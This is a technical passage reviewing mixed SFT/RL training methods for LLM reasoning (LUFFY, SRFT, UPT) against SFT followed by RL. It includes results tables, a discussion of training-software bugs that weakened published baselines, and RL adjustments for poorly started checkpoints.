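LUFFY adds an example solution to the group of rollouts. If a group has seven rollouts and one example, and every rollout fails, the mean reward is 1/8, so the example has an advantage of +0.875 and each failed rollout has an advantage of −0.125. A problem the model can't solve therefore still produces a gradient.

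The example did not come from the policy, so LUFFY also limits its influence. In place of the usual probability ratio $r$, it uses $r/(r+0.1)$. Implementations usually treat the example's author as having given every token a probability of 1, which makes $r$ simply the model's own probability $p$. The resulting push on a token, before multiplying by the advantage, has a weight of

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}$$

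LUFFY's weight on a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ is 0.01 at $p = 0.001$, 0.25 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, whereas SFT's weight is always 1. LUFFY therefore gives the most weight to tokens that are somewhat unlikely under the model, and very little to those with a probability near zero.

SRFT trains on both sources at every step and uses entropy to balance them. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, add up four losses. Two come from the example solutions, one by ordinary imitation and one by an RL update like LUFFY's. The other two make the model's correct rollouts more likely and its wrong ones less likely. The weights on imitation and on correct rollouts are

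$$w_{\text{imitate}} = 0.5\,e^{-H}, \qquad w_{\text{correct}} = 0.1\,e^{H}$$

At an entropy of 1 nat, the weight on the examples is 0.18 and the weight on reinforcing the model's own outputs is 0.27. As entropy approaches zero, these weights move to 0.5 and 0.1, so the model learns more from the examples and reinforces its own outputs less as those outputs become less varied.

Fu and colleagues tested these weights by replacing each in turn with a constant 1. The average score fell from 59.1 to 55.1 when they replaced the imitation weight and to 56.2 when they replaced the other. But 1 is at least twice the original imitation weight, and about ten times the other weight when entropy is low. The scores could therefore have fallen because the constant weights were too large, rather than because they didn't adapt.

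UPT chooses between SFT and RL separately for each prompt. It samples a group of rollouts and compares their success rate with a threshold. At or below the threshold, it trains the model to imitate the example solution, and above it, it uses GRPO. With a threshold of zero and eight rollouts per group, UPT uses imitation only when every rollout fails. This happens 85% of the time for a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, 43% of the time at a success rate of 10%, and 0.4% of the time at 50%. Each problem can therefore switch from SFT to RL at a different point in training, and can switch back if the model gets worse at it.

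In principle, UPT can help with both kinds of bad start, because it has the model imitate an example whenever every attempt at a prompt fails, whether the model lacks the skill or has settled on a wrong answer. It doesn't help with prompts the model always solves, but those don't need help. The drawback is that the model imitates examples on the problems where they are likely to differ most from what it would write itself.

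### Mixed methods against two separate stages

Ding and colleagues compared these methods with separate stages on Qwen2.5-7B. The mixed methods improved quickly at first. LUFFY reached about 71.5 within 25 exaFLOPs of training, when SFT alone was at 69.8. LUFFY then levelled off, as RL alone did.

| Training | Ceiling or peak score |
|---|---|
| LUFFY | 72.7 |
| RL alone | 74.3 |
| SFT alone | 76.9 |
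| SFT, then RL | 78.1 |

LUFFY did best of the three mixed methods. UPT levelled off at a lower score than RL alone. SRFT's scores fluctuated 2.6 times as much as those of RL alone, and its training was unstable even when it started from a checkpoint that had finished SFT.

Ding and colleagues used 889,000 solutions for SFT but only a subset of 37,000 problems for the mixed methods. They argue that the subset was enough because the mixed methods levelled off or became unstable within one pass through it. A model may still learn less from the smaller set, so the gap between 72.7 and 78.1 may partly reflect the difference in data, as well as the choice between mixing SFT with RL and running them separately.

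Llama3.2-3B starts at about 2 and gains almost nothing from RL alone. LUFFY raised its score to 8.5 and UPT to 12.2, compared with 68.7 for SFT followed by RL. Mixing therefore helped an unprepared model, but far less than a full SFT stage before RL did.

The mixed methods did better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pre-training on mathematics. UPT and LUFFY improved noticeably faster on it than the alternatives did with the same amount of computation. Ding and colleagues conclude that these methods depend heavily on the model's existing knowledge. A model that can already solve many of the problems gets useful rewards from the start and needs the examples only to fill gaps.

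Most of the published evidence for mixing uses this same model. For example, Fu and colleagues report that SRFT averages 59.5 on five mathematics tests, compared with 54.5 for SFT followed by RL. In their comparison, RL added only 0.2 points to the SFT score, a surprisingly small gain for a standard pipeline.

### Faults in the SFT baselines

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of these comparisons had used a badly trained SFT model. They identified two bugs in widely used training software.

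The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. When a batch is too big for memory, the software splits it into smaller pieces, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients together. If the developer moved the optimiser to the computer's main memory to save space, the optimiser received only the first piece's gradient. With eight equal pieces, the model would have learned from an eighth of each batch. The bug entered the code in September 2024 and gave no error message.

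Because of the second bug, OpenRLHF and other programs averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results across pieces. If one piece has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each token in the first counts nine times as much as a token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without these bugs and averaged the scores on five mathematics tests and one general test. With both bugs, the model scored 48.3 after SFT. Fixing only the loss raised this to 49.1, fixing only the optimiser to 53.4, and fixing both to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on different software without the optimiser bug, so that bug weakened only the models they were compared with. SRFT's baseline had another problem, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced this baseline, it scored 48.3, compared with 53.8 at the usual settings.

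Limozin and colleagues then ran 500 steps of GRPO from the corrected SFT model. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for Qwen and five for Llama. The mixed methods' Qwen scores come from the original papers.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 14.4 |
| UPT | 52.7 | 21.5 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 |
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL, corrected | 57.0 | 43.7 |

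On Llama, corrected SFT beat every mixed method before RL began. RL then started with a training reward of about 60%, while LUFFY's stayed low throughout its 500 steps. On Qwen, the lead over SRFT was 3.8 points. A shorter version with 50 RL steps and a higher learning rate scored 55.6 and used about half of LUFFY's computation. This seems to conflict with the speed advantage that Ding and colleagues saw on the same model, but their SFT stage was far larger, so its benefit took much longer to appear.

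SRFT's one remaining advantage was on three tests outside mathematics, where it averaged 62.5, compared with 59.9 for the corrected pipeline. Limozin and colleagues also point out that a mixed stage might still help after good SFT, since the original papers present mixing as a replacement for SFT and do not test the two together. The unstable SRFT run from a finished SFT checkpoint is discouraging, but it is a single case.

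Weak baselines may also have flattered the methods that change the SFT loss. Wang and colleagues used the same base model, the same 46,000 solutions and the same number of GRPO steps as Limozin and colleagues. The two papers score the Minerva test differently, but the averages on the other five mathematics tests are roughly comparable:

| SFT method | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Wang and colleagues | 49.1 | 54.0 |
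| CurioSFT, Wang and colleagues | 51.2 | 59.4 |
| Standard with both bugs, Limozin and colleagues | 49.3 | – |
| Standard, corrected, Limozin and colleagues | 54.6 | 59.6 |

Well-trained standard SFT did as well after RL as CurioSFT. Wang and colleagues' standard SFT model scored almost the same as the one with both bugs. That may be a coincidence, because a poorly chosen learning rate can have the same effect as the bugs. But the similarity leaves it unclear whether CurioSFT would improve on a stronger baseline. On the three tests outside mathematics, CurioSFT was still 1.8 points ahead of the corrected pipeline after RL.

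Bugs like these also affect when to stop training. A run that drops most of each batch has learned from less data than its number of epochs suggests, so a checkpoint that looks overtrained with one training program might be undertrained with another.

### Adjusting reinforcement learning to a poor start

A developer who already has a checkpoint can change the RL stage instead. The table shows what four common adjustments could do for the two kinds of poor start.

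| Adjustment | Too few successes | Too little variety |
|---|---|---|
| Replace degenerate groups | Helps if there are some successes | Helps only on problems with mixed results |
| Loosen the upper clip | Little effect until successes appear | Strengthens rare successes faster |
| Sample larger groups | Catches rare successes, at a higher cost | Catches a few more alternatives |
| Start with easier problems | Raises the success rate | Little effect if the model always solves them |

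Dynamic sampling replaces groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. This avoids wasted updates but takes more rollouts per update. At a success rate of 2%, a developer has to sample about 6.7 groups of eight to get one with mixed results. Ding and colleagues count one unit of computation for generating a group and three for training on it. Each useful group then takes 9.7 units with dynamic sampling, compared with 26.8 if GRPO trains on every group. If the model never solves a problem, resampling can't help, and the method moves on to other problems.

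The looser upper clip suits a model whose outputs have narrowed, because unlikely tokens that earn rewards become likely sooner. The usual limit lets a token's probability rise by about 20% in each round before the algorithm stops raising it, and the looser one allows 28%. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and always earns a reward needs about 22 rounds to reach 0.5 under the usual limit and 16 under the looser one. Clipping slows the rise of unlikely tokens in SFT, where they come from another author. Raising them faster makes more sense in RL, where the model wrote the token itself in an attempt that succeeded.

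Larger groups help only in proportion to the extra attempts they require, because regrouping the same attempts creates no new successes. Easier problems can help an under-trained model more. If they raise its success rate from 2% to 20%, the share of degenerate groups of eight falls from 85% to 17%. A narrowed model may already solve the easier problems every time, in which case it learns nothing from them.

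Little evidence shows whether any of these methods can rescue a checkpoint already known to be poor. The strongest evidence for dynamic sampling comes from Ding and colleagues' 6-epoch checkpoint, where it avoided the collapse seen with plain GRPO. But that checkpoint was not poor in general, since a later recipe raised its fitted ceiling by several points. That recipe used the looser clip but also changed the batch size, the entropy bonus and the way GRPO scales rewards, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the clip.

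Aphale and Liu's late checkpoint got much worse during RL even though they already used the looser clip. Dynamic sampling might not have prevented this either, because they estimated that few of the checkpoint's groups were degenerate when the decline began. The comparisons of SFT checkpoints did not test whether larger groups or starting with easier problems would help. For a checkpoint that has had far too much SFT, the repair with the most direct support is to average its weights with the base model's before RL, as Liu and colleagues did.
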